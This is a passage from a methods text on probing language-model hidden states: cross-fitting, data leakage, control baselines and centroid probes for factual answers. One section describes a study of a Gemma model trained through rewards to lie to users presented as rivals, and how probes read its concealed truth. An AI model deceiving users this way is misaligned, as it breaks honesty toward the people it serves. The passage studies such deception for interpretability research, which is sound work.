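$$g=(c_A-c_B)\cdot h-\tfrac12\left(\|c_A\|^2-\|c_B\|^2\right)$$

is positive. The centroid $c_A$ contains $h$ itself with weight $1/n$, so $c_A\cdot h$ includes the term $\|h\|^2/n$, which is about $d/n$. Every other product in $c_A\cdot h$ and $c_B\cdot h$ pairs $h$ with an independent state and averages zero. The two centroids have the same expected length, so the last term averages zero as well. The expected margin is therefore $d/n$.

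Its spread comes mostly from the dot product of $h$ with the noise in $c_A-c_B$. Each coordinate of that difference has variance $2/n$, so over $d$ coordinates the variance of the product is about $2d/n$. In units of its own standard deviation, the expected margin is

$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{2d/n}}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}} .$$

With $d=4{,}096$ and 40 questions per answer, this is about 7, and the probe almost never misclassifies its training states. With 128 dimensions it is about 1.3, which gives an accuracy of about 90%. A new state did not contribute to either centroid, so its expected margin is zero and the probe is right half the time.

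More possible answers don't remove the problem. With 24 equally common answers, 40 questions per answer and 128 dimensions, training states that are pure noise are still nearest to their own centroid about 45% of the time, compared with 4% by chance.

Whitening makes the overfitting worse because it lets thousands of low-variance dimensions contribute their noise. If the dimensions have unequal variances $v_j$, the same derivation holds with $d$ replaced by $(\sum v_j)^2/\sum v_j^2$, the effective number of dimensions. In the earlier example of one dimension with variance 10,000 and 4,095 with variance 1, this number is only 2, and the advantage with 40 questions per answer is 0.16 standard deviations. Whitening evens out the variances, which brings the advantage back to 7 standard deviations.

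When the states do contain some signal, optimism changes the shape of the layer curve as well as its height. Let the true means be a distance $D$ apart. Adding the signal to the margin gives

$$\text{fitting accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{D^2+\tfrac{2d}{n}}\right).$$

Accuracy on new questions follows the earlier formula for sample size. The next table applies both formulas to 2,000 questions in 4,096 dimensions, with 1,000 questions per answer. It includes layers 10 and 11 of the earlier invented model and adds a layer 9 where the means coincide.

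| | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy on fitting questions | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| Accuracy on new questions | 50% | 72% | 95% |
| Optimism | 42 points | 24 points | 4 points |

The half-rise rule puts the onset at layer 11 on new questions. On the fitting questions, layer 9 already meets the rule, although its states contain no information about the answer. Optimism is largest where the signal is weakest, so subtracting a constant from the fitting curve wouldn't correct the error.

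### Cross-fitting

The remedy is to score each question with a probe fitted without it. Cross-fitting does this for all questions in turn:

1. Put questions that are versions of one another, or that share a subject, into one group. Assign whole groups at random to $K$ folds, usually five or ten, and keep the mix of answers similar across folds.
2. Set one fold aside. On the other folds only, compute the mean state, the PCA directions and the whitening, choose the penalty, and fit the probe.
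3. Apply all of this unchanged to the states in the fold set aside, and record the predicted answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other fold, so that each question ends up with one out-of-fold prediction.
5. Pool the predictions and compute the share that match the chosen answers.

If $k(i)$ is the fold that contains question $i$, and $\hat y_\ell^{(-k)}$ is the layer-$\ell$ probe fitted without fold $k$, the result for $N$ questions is

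$$\text{decodability at layer }\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[\hat y_\ell^{(-k(i))}(h_{\ell,i})=y_i\right].$$

Cross-fitting probes on a 32-layer model with five folds means fitting 160 probes, one for each layer and fold. Every layer should use the same folds, because otherwise part of the difference between two layers comes from how the questions were split.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses a version in which one can check the separation directly. The probe is a ridge regression on labels coded +1 and −1, so its scores are a fixed matrix times the vector of labels. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the influence of question $j$'s label on question $i$'s score, and it is exactly zero whenever the two questions are in the same fold.

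A single held-out split amounts to stopping after step 3. The score isn't inflated by testing on training questions, but it comes from only one fold. With 500 questions and a true decodability of 70%, a test on 100 of them has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Scoring all 500 reduces this to about 2 points, or somewhat more because the folds share training data. A small test set may also contain very few examples of some answer. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 120 cases, 20 of them positive, in which a small random test set held three positives on average. Repeating five-fold cross-validation 20 times, with about four positives in every fold, reduced the standard deviation of accuracy to 1.2 points. Average accuracy did not improve, but the result depended less on how the cases happened to be divided.

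Cross-fitting slightly underestimates how accurate a probe fitted on all the questions would be on new ones. With five folds, each probe trains on only 80% of the questions, which makes it slightly worse. In the example above, layer 10 would score about 70% instead of 72%.

The same rotation of folds is also used to choose settings, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A researcher might try ten penalties, compute a cross-validated accuracy for each, and keep the penalty with the highest. That accuracy is then too high, because the penalty was chosen partly by luck. In cross-fitting, this search belongs inside step 2, on a further split of the training folds, without the held-out fold. Braun chooses the ridge penalty this way.

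The name "cross-fitting" comes from econometrics, where Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues made it standard in 2018 with *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. Their method estimates the effect of a treatment, such as that of a training programme on wages, while adjusting for many background characteristics. It predicts both the outcome and the treatment from those characteristics, then relates the two sets of prediction errors. If they computed the errors on the same people they used to fit the predictions, overfitting would make the errors too small and could bias the estimated effect. They therefore fitted the predictions on one part of the data, computed the errors on another, swapped the parts and averaged the results.

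In *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, Lee and Kim (2026) apply the idea to a small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one. Their method fills in the missing labels with predictions, then corrects for the predictions' average error on the labelled sample. They use out-of-fold predictions for the correction, and prove that the resulting estimate of a mean approaches the true value and is approximately normal in large samples. In both settings the prediction is a step towards estimating some other quantity, whereas a probing study reports the prediction's accuracy itself. Probing studies can use the same splitting scheme, but these theorems don't cover the error in an onset layer.

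Cross-fitting also corrects estimates of distance. Hai and Li wanted to measure the distance between two class means relative to the noise around them. The naive estimate squares the observed difference between the means, which turns every error into a positive contribution. In a test with 768 dimensions, 300 examples and a true distance of zero, this estimate was 3.24, which would imply that a linear probe could be 95% accurate. The error formula from the discussion of sample size predicts almost the same value, $\sqrt{4\times768/300}\approx3.2$.

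The cross-fitted version estimates the difference on each half of the data and multiplies the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages to zero. The cross-fitted estimate was 0.50. Across tests with many dimensions per example, its typical error was 8%, compared with 75% for the naive estimate.

### Keeping related questions together

Assigning questions to folds individually is not enough if some of them are near copies. Suppose a study asks each question in two wordings, and the random split puts one in training and the other in the test fold. The model will usually give both the same answer, and the two states will be similar, so the probe can predict the answer by matching the question to its other wording.

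In the pure-noise derivation, if the two states have correlation $\rho$, the copy in the training set raises the test state's expected margin from zero to $\rho d/n$, which is $\rho\sqrt{d/(2n)}$ standard deviations. With 128 dimensions, 40 questions per answer and a correlation of 0.9, the supposedly held-out accuracy reaches 87%, even though nothing in the states would help with an unfamiliar question. Shuffling the answer options of a multiple-choice question creates the same kind of copies, at least when the labels refer to the content of the options rather than their letters.

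A grouped split prevents this, and several studies from 2026 use one. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) examine how much a model's state changes when a question about the same fact is asked in another wording, format or language. They have 76,766 queries about 4,411 items, or about 17 per item, so with a random five-fold split, practically every test query would have another query about the same item in the training set. They therefore keep all queries about an item in one fold. They do the same when they estimate the general shift caused by a change of language or format, so that no item contributes to its own correction.

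Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturb a model's activations at one of nine sentences and fit a logistic probe to identify which one. They keep all trials from the same passage in the same fold. Each fold's probe is trained on 288 trials in 5,120 dimensions, far too few trials for its accuracy on them to be informative. In the fully trained 32-billion-parameter model, the probe was right on 99.1% of the held-out trials.

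In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) predicts from a model's states whether its answer will be correct. For earlier versions, Kirin built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random without grouping them, which put rows from the same item in both the training and test sets and inflated the results. Kirin also trained a probe to compare two candidate answers using pairs in random order, but every test pair had the better candidate first, so a preference for the first position looked like skill. The current version groups by question throughout, including when it chooses the number of PCA directions and the penalty, and it tests both orders.

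The size of the leak depends on the dataset's design. Hai and Li compared grouped and random folds on the same data and found that random folds raised AUC by at most 0.011. But each context in their data appears once with each label, such as the same sentence about a doctor with "man" and with "woman", so recognising the context doesn't help a probe guess the label. In factual questions the context largely determines the answer, so the same comparison could give a very different result. Hai and Li recommend the comparison as a way to measure leakage, and it takes little compute.

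How broad the groups should be depends on the claim. Grouping by question tests whether the probe works on unfamiliar questions, but two different questions about Aníbal Ponce may still produce similar states in the model. Rana therefore splits the data by subject.

### Preprocessing and the choice of layer

Information from the test fold can also enter through steps that seem harmless. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effects of several such errors on 2,047 datasets by running a correct five-fold analysis and then repeating it with one deliberate error. The table gives the average effect on AUC.

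| Mistake | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Fitting scaling, PCA or similar steps on all the data | at most about +0.005 |
| Choosing among model configurations by test performance | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

These are ordinary data tables, with a median of 1,901 rows and 18 columns. Roth expects the effect of preprocessing to grow with the ratio of columns to rows. That ratio is about 0.01 for such a table but often above 1 for a language model's states, so the reassuring figure for PCA may not apply to those states.

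Some preprocessing steps are less of a concern because they use the states but not the answers. These include the overall mean, PCA and whitening by the total covariance. If the answers were random, these steps could not reveal a held-out answer, even if they were fitted on the held-out states. They can still change how well a probe reads a real signal. Whitening by the within-class covariance does use the answers, because it subtracts from each state the centroid of its own answer. Choosing the dimensions that correlate best with the answer uses them even more directly. In Roth's tables with more than one column per ten rows, selecting columns on all the data added 0.018 to AUC on average. Fitting every step inside the training folds avoids having to judge which ones are safe.

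Choosing a layer is also a form of selection. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true decodability of 70%, and a researcher tests each on 200 questions. The standard error at each layer is 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 77% on average. In practice, the layers share questions and have similar states, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. Roth found that the gain from choosing the best seed disappeared by about 5,000 rows, which suggests that layer selection inflates scores most in small studies.

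Under the half-rise rule, a peak that is six points too high raises the threshold by three points and can delay the estimated onset. A fixed threshold tends to make the estimate too early, because noise at any early layer can push the score over it.

*Nested selection* separates choosing a layer from scoring it. For each outer fold, the researcher runs all of cross-fitting on the remaining folds, including the rule that picks a layer, and then scores that layer on the outer fold. Five outer folds give five selected layers, each scored on questions that weren't used to select it. If the rule picks layers 15, 15, 15, 16 and 15, the onset is fairly stable. If it picks 9, 15, 12, 21 and 15, the average of 14.4 means little. The five runs share much of their data, so the spread of the selected layers understates the uncertainty, even when they agree closely.

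Rubin and colleagues used this kind of selection in one comparison. For a network with random, untrained weights, they chose the layer on data from two random seeds and scored it on the third. They chose layer 60 of 64 in all three rotations, and the probe there was right 30.5% of the time, against a chance level of 11.1%. For their main result they used layer 24 throughout, which they fixed after looking at a wider sweep. The accuracy was 99.1%, too high for selection to explain much of it, but the same practice would be risky for a result near a threshold.

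### Accuracy below chance

Once the leaks are removed, held-out accuracy is sometimes well below chance. The usual cause is a dependence between training and test data, though it may look as if the probe learned the answer backwards.

The simplest case is *leave-one-out* cross-validation, in which each question is its own fold. Suppose there are 100 questions, half with answer A and half with answer B. Holding out an A question leaves 49 As and 50 Bs for training, so a probe that finds no signal predicts the more common answer, B, and is wrong. When a B question is held out, the probe predicts A and is wrong again, so its accuracy over the whole set is 0%.

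Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured the effect on random data, where AUC should average 0.5. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest neighbours averaged 0.48, because their predictions follow the training frequencies less closely. Larger test sets weaken the bias but don't remove it unless every training set has the same mix of answers. Holding out one A and one B together brought logistic regression back to 0.50. Austin and colleagues also propose deleting one training example whose label is the opposite of the held-out example's. On 49 real datasets, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

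The bias can also distort the choice of penalty. A strongly penalised probe's predictions stay closer to the answer frequencies, so leave-one-out scores make the probe look worse than it is. A search based on these scores will therefore favour penalties that are too weak.

Centroid probes have a related problem with unequal counts. If the noise has variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, a centroid averaged from $n_a$ states is off by a squared distance of about $d/n_a$. This adds the same amount to the expected squared distance from a new state, so a centroid based on fewer states tends to be further away. With ten questions per answer in 4,096 dimensions, leaving one question out leaves its answer with a centroid of nine states, while the other answer's centroid has ten. In pure noise, the probe is then right only about 23% of the time. With 40 questions per answer, it is right 46% of the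 time.

The same effect biases the centroid probe against rare answers in any split. With 128 dimensions, a state of pure noise is nearer to the centroid of an answer with 100 training questions than to the centroid of an answer with ten about 93% of the time. Subtracting $d/n_a$ from each squared distance corrects for this, as does using the same number of training states for each answer.

*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows how a careful design can produce 0% accuracy. Its example is a brain-imaging experiment with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. To balance the order, A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. The measurement depends only on order, and is 10 for the first trial in a run and 20 for the second.

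| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Over all four runs, both conditions average 15, so a standard comparison of means correctly finds no difference. When run 1 is held out, the remaining As average 16.7 and the remaining Bs 13.3. The held-out A, at 10, is closer to the B average, and the held-out B, at 20, is closer to the A average, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens when any other run is held out. Because the two conditions have equal totals, any difference between them in the training data implies the opposite difference in the test data.

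A balanced set of questions can behave in the same way. Suppose a study discards yes-or-no questions about Finland until five with the answer "yes" and five with the answer "no" remain. The states for these questions probably share a strong component for Finland. If a random split puts five "yes" questions and three "no" questions in training, the probe learns to associate Finland with "yes", but both test questions have the answer "no". A grouped split removes the problem by keeping all ten questions in the same fold, so it guards against scores that are too low as well as too high.

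Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the design's own variables. In a language-model study, one could replace each state with only the number of its prompt template, or with its subject, and run the whole cross-fitting procedure on that. If the score is clearly above or below chance, the design can produce such a score without the model's state.

### Pooled scores and their uncertainty

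Step 5 of cross-fitting pools predictions from different probes. This has little effect on accuracy, because each probe compares the candidate answers on its own scale and only the winning answer is pooled. AUC is more sensitive to pooling because it compares scores between questions. With five equal folds, about 80% of these comparisons are between scores from two different probes, whose constants and weights may differ.

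Suppose one probe gives its "yes" questions a score of 0.9 and its "no" questions 0.6, and another gives 0.4 and 0.1. Each probe has an AUC of 1 on its own fold. When the scores are pooled, the second probe's "yes" questions rank below the first probe's "no" questions, and the AUC drops to 0.75. Computing AUC within each fold and averaging avoids this, provided that every fold has enough examples of both answers. Austin and colleagues found low scores for a similar reason. In leave-one-out, the general level of each probe's scores shifts with the label of the question it leaves out.

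Hai and Li checked pooled AUC under conditions closer to a typical probing study, with five grouped folds and features of pure noise. The average AUC was within 0.007 of 0.5, so pooling caused no visible bias. It did add spread, making the standard deviation 17% to 31% larger than the textbook formula for independent scores implies.

The extra spread arises because the folds are not independent experiments, as *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) explains in general terms. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their questions. Repeating the procedure with new random folds doesn't provide independent evidence either, since it reuses the same questions. When Hai and Li treated five repetitions as independent, a test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 22% to 37% of the time. Multiplying the textbook standard deviation by 1.4, as they now do, lowered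 the rate to between 1.7% and 4.1%. Roth found a similar problem with confidence intervals computed from the scores of separate folds, which should have contained the true value 95% of the time but contained it 55% of the time.

Resampling is an alternative, but it has to keep each group intact and repeat the fitting. Kirin resamples whole questions because several answers to one question are not independent evidence. Braun compared two ways of testing a probe's score when there was no effect to find. Resampling the questions while keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases, depending on the setting. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe each time gave false alarms in 2.0% to 2.5%.

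A bootstrap that refits the probe can reintroduce leakage. It draws questions with replacement, so some appear more than once, and the copies may land in different folds. In a deliberately faulty setting with duplicated examples, even Hai and Li's corrected test had a false-alarm rate of 12%. Copies of a question need to stay in one fold, like any other group.

Even when the scores at every layer are free of optimism, noise elsewhere in the calculation can lead to a false conclusion. Braun wanted to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. At each layer, Braun trained a cross-fitted probe to distinguish the suspect questions from reference questions believed to be absent from the training data. A second set of probes, trained to distinguish two halves of the reference questions, gave a baseline curve for ordinary differences in wording. The test compared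 the shapes of the two curves. The sample sizes also had to match, because in one simulation a baseline from half as many questions raised the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 21.7%.

In the tests on real models, the baseline depended on how the reference questions were randomly divided. When Braun repeated the division with different random seeds, the baseline varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test had assumed for all chance variation combined. Including this variation raised the p-value of one comparison from 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence of contamination, to 0.0745. Braun reported no contamination in any of the models, including those that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions.

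## Controls for what the prompt alone gives away

Cross-fitting keeps a probe from memorising its test questions, but the probe can still use clues in their wording. Suppose a model answers "Argentina" to most questions about people with Spanish names and "Finland" to most questions about people with Finnish ones. If attention copies traces of the name to the answer position in the first few layers, a probe that picks up only those traces will beat chance on new questions. The score is valid, because spelling does predict the answer, but the layer curve would rise before the model had retrieved anyone's citizenship.

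### Shuffled labels

The simplest control is to shuffle the answers among the questions and rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty. *From Behavior to Mechanism* did this with Llama-3.3-70B. Given 100 requests with a mildly objectionable premise, the model replied to 42 with a clarifying question instead of an answer. A logistic probe at every fourth layer predicted which requests would get a question from the state at the answer position. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so chance is 0.5 despite the uneven split.

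Every probed layer from 4 onward scored higher than shuffled labels could explain, based on 200 shuffles per layer. From layer 16 onward, the real score was higher than all 200 shuffled scores, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

If a probe is clearly more accurate with the real labels than with shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling the labels would also expose a mistake such as selecting dimensions by their labels on all the data. It doesn't expose near copies of a question in different folds, unless the researcher gives all copies the same shuffled label. It also can't rule out clues in the wording, because it breaks every link between question and answer, including the wording.

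Shuffling can also show that the theoretical chance level is the wrong baseline. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) probed Qwen3-8B for which of five kinds of help a conversation needed. Chance was 0.20, but probes with shuffled labels scored about 0.29. The probe with real labels scored 0.51 before the model wrote out its reasoning and 0.34 afterwards. The later score is 0.14 above chance but only about 0.05 above the shuffled-label score.

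### Control tasks

A control task also uses random labels, but gives the same label to every example that shares a given feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea for part-of-speech tagging in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

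A linear probe on states from the language model ELMo scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the network's score was much weaker evidence about ELMo, since the network could learn almost any tagging.

The control also changed which of ELMo's layers scored higher. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

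A control task needs a feature that appears in both training and test data. If every question about a person stays in one fold, a probe can't learn to predict a random label for each person in the test data, and the control does no more than an ordinary shuffle. The researcher then has to assign the random labels to a feature that recurs across folds, such as the question template.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied states from a model's written-out reasoning, each into a run where the model had to answer at once. A probe then predicted from the state whether the copy would produce the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising how far along a state was, and the paper therefore used position as a control.

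They cross-fitted two controls in the same way as the real probe. The first gave all states at a position the same random label. The second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe had an average AUC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the controls. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. A study of factual questions could similarly shuffle answers only among questions that share a template.

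*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) counted a detection only if selectivity, the probe's margin over its control, was at least 0.05. The probes were small neural networks trained to read the answers to 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from the states of six models. The study counted a probe as right if the answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. A matching control was trained on the same states, but with the answers shuffled among the inputs.

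On a task about the colours of objects, the controls scored 0.88 to 0.99, at least as high as the real probes, which scored 0.82 to 0.88. There are so few colours that a probe can ignore the object, list the ten most common colours and usually be right. Without the controls, the probe scores would have looked like clear detections in all six models. The rule removed all six false detections. For the first letter of a word in one Gemma model, by contrast, the probe scored 0.91 and the control 0.35.

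When the control scores 0.99, even a perfect probe beats it by only 0.01 and fails the rule, so failing isn't evidence that the information is absent. Counting only the top-scoring token would probably have left more room for a difference between the probe and the control. A baseline that always lists the ten most common colours would have revealed the problem without the need to train a second probe.

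*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks, arguing that the random task is too unlike the real one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be present in the representation. A state that identifies the word also determines any label assigned to that word, so success on the control doesn't come from the probe alone.

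### Classifiers that see only the text

To measure how much the wording gives away, researchers train a classifier on the text of the questions, without the model's states. They usually use logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give more weight to those that are rare in the collection. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* accepts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both this classifier and the majority baseline.

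The text baseline can be high. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), which sorts questions into six levels of difficulty, word counts alone gave 73% accuracy, where chance was 17%. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for flattering replies with a classifier trained on the text of the replies. The probes' AUC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the classifier's in a Gemma model, and 0.03 to 0.08 higher in a Llama model.

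A high text baseline can move the onset to a later layer. In the invented five-layer curve used earlier, decodability peaked at 90%, and the half-rise rule put the onset at layer 4, where decodability was 72%. If a text classifier scored 60% on the same questions, the halfway point between that baseline and the peak would be 75%, so the onset would move to layer 5.

The control is most useful in Mendi and Bent's main experiment, where Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. When the model reasoned first, a probe on its state before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, against 0.631 from the text alone, a difference smaller than the variation between splits. The probe's AUC was still near the text baseline three quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end.

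Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning. The probe scored 0.997 at the prompt in that version, against 0.621 for the text. This shows that the decision can be readable at that position, so the low score in the reasoning model isn't simply a failure of the method. The reasoning model's result also depends on the material, because the probe had a modest advantage over the text even before the reasoning began when full conversations replaced the three-line reconstructions.

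Beating a TF-IDF text classifier is only a minimum requirement for a probe. The classifier ignores most word order, and it can't connect a surname with a country if the surname wasn't in its training data. A language model's early layers may capture word order and make that connection, so a probe can beat the classifier because the state contains a better summary of the question, even if it doesn't contain an answer yet.

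### The same probe on another model

A stronger control replaces the text classifier with a second language model that doesn't show the behaviour. The researcher runs the same prompts through this model and fits the same kind of probe to its states, using the first model's behaviour as the labels. Whatever this probe can predict must come from the second model's representation of the prompt.

As a control, *From Behavior to Mechanism* probed the states of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that never produced the responses in question. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72 because the requests that drew clarifying questions were more ambiguous. In the 70B model, the probe scored 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then levelled off between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36, with a peak of 0.866.

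The apparent onset depends heavily on the choice of control. The behaviour is readable from layer 4 of 80 by the shuffle test. But layer 20 is hardly better than the 1B model, so a clear advantage over that model appears only somewhere between layers 20 and 36.

The gap of about 14 points at the peak is probably not due to chance, although with 100 requests each score has a standard error of 3 to 5 points. The study acknowledges that part of the gap may exist because the larger model represents the same prompt in more detail. A second model of similar size would be a fairer comparison.

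Another problem is that similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own states or another model's. Their three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, another model's states usually worked about as well as the model's own.

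That might mean the probes read only the difficulty of the question, but it could also happen if they read whether the model itself will succeed. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so states that reveal one model's success would also predict another's most of the time. In that case, the control removes the signal the researcher is looking for.

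Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes on the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on this subset could exploit the fact that one model is right whenever the other is wrong. On this subset, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, which grew from the early-to-middle layers onward. They had no advantage for maths problems at any layer.

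### When the chosen answer is usually correct

Even a probe that decodes an answer rather than the prompt's wording may decode the correct answer instead of the one the model chose. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, the chosen and correct answers differ on only 5% of them, so a probe fitted to the chosen answers can score 95% by decoding only the correct answer.

Suppose the correct answer becomes readable at layer 12, but the model's choice, including its mistakes, becomes readable only at layer 20. The curve for the chosen answer would jump to 95% at layer 12 and rise to 100% at layer 20. Of the five onset rules compared earlier, all but the peak rule would give layer 12.

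The model's mistakes can show whether a probe reads the model's choice or the correct answer. On those questions, a probe that reads the correct answer scores 0% against the chosen answer, while one that reads the choice scores 100%. Mistakes therefore need their own plot of probe accuracy by layer, if there are enough of them. To get 25 mistakes on average, a study needs 500 questions when the model is 95% accurate and 2,500 when it is 99% accurate. Even with 25 mistakes, the standard error of the probe's accuracy on them can be as large as 10 percentage points. A study needs fewer questions if they are harder. In the SuperGPQA experiment described earlier, the model was right only about 41% of the time.

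In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the two labels agree completely during fitting and disagree completely during testing. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. It replies with one of two letters, and the code linking letters to bits changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

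With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be reading either. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement during fitting "perfect aliasing". With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the same probe's AUCs for them must add up to 1.

The main test used a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals and did so on every rival trial. At the final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on these trials, averaged over three training runs. Its AUC for the prescribed answer was therefore 0.994, because that answer was always the opposite of the true bit. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same states, so the information was still there. Someone who took the ally-fitted probe for a truth probe could wrongly conclude from its low score that the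 model had hidden or erased the truth.

The change happened partway through the network. In one run, the ally-fitted probe ranked the true bit correctly in earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 at the next. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. Ally trials alone couldn't have shown that the probes had switched from one label to the other.

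Testing a probe on more ally trials doesn't solve the problem. For one version of the instructions given to a Llama model, Jayabahu compared a newly fitted probe with one fitted under different instructions. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on rival trials the new probe's AUC for the true bit was 0.080 and the other probe's was 0.986.

The aliasing doesn't always produce a collapse. For two models that gave every rival the same answer, whatever the secret bit, the probes fitted on ally trials had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The comparison with the probe fitted on both kinds of trial is also uneven, because that probe's training data included labelled lies and had about twice as many examples. And since the deceptive Gemma model always gave rivals the prescribed answer, the experiment can't distinguish a probe that detects the prescribed answer from one that detects the answer the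 model will give.

The prompt also states the bit outright, so the successful probe may just read a copy of it. In a harder version, a Gemma model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which is hard to explain by copying. But no model lied reliably in that version, so Jayabahu could not repeat the main result there.

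Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a similar confound in more ordinary tasks, solving maths problems and naming actors in films. The two labels were whether an answer was correct and whether the model, when asked afterwards, judged it correct. These usually agree, so Lu looked at cases where they conflict. The probe was the mass-mean direction from wrong to correct answers, computed from states at the end of each answer without using the model's judgements.

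Lu fitted this direction to correctness labels on one task and tested it on cases from the other task where the model's judgement conflicted with the correct answer. In all eight comparisons, across four models, the direction followed the model's opinion, ranking wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. Lu kept only confident judgements, and only questions that the model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use.

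## Centroid probes on factual questions

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana uses a whitened centroid probe to track the chosen answer through the layers of four language models. In each model, decodability jumps at a single layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. The results below come from the paper's second version (October 2026), which differs from the first.

### The questions and the centroids

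The 2,256 questions come from Wikidata, a database of facts. They share only 62 answers, each a country, city, language or sport, so that answers recur often enough to have a centroid. Models recall popular facts much more accurately than obscure ones, so Rana took about a third of the subjects from each of three levels of popularity. The least popular subjects have articles in one to four language editions of Wikipedia, and the most popular in 20 or more.

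A language model wrote alternative wordings of the questions, of which 4,323 passed an automatic filter. A rewording had to contain the subject's exact name and could not mention any candidate answer or a word that gives one away, such as "Argentine". Each question also appeared in multiple-choice form, with its four options in four orders. Each model answered 15,603 prompts. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B, all trained to follow instructions.

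Rana measured decodability, which the paper calls readability, as follows:

1. Divide the subjects into a training half and a test half, with all questions about a subject on the same side.
2. At each layer, find the 128 directions in which the training states vary most, and whiten them. Before whitening, move each variance 10% of the way towards the average, so that directions with almost no variation don't get blown up.
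3. Average the training states for each answer the model gave. An answer gets a centroid only if the model gave it to at least five training questions about at least three subjects.
4. For each test question, find the nearest centroid among answers of the right kind, such as countries, and check whether it belongs to the answer the model gave.

Test questions don't count if the model's answer has no centroid. This is unavoidable with a centroid probe, but it means the layer curve describes only the more common answers. The curves for different models also cover somewhat different questions, since a weaker model probably gives more answers that are rare or off the list.

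The minimum of five questions is low for 128 dimensions, so the centroid probe's bias against rare answers could be strong here. The bias matters most where the signal is weak, so it may lower the early part of the curve and make the later rise look steeper. Subtracting the expected error from each squared distance, as described earlier, would show how large this effect is.

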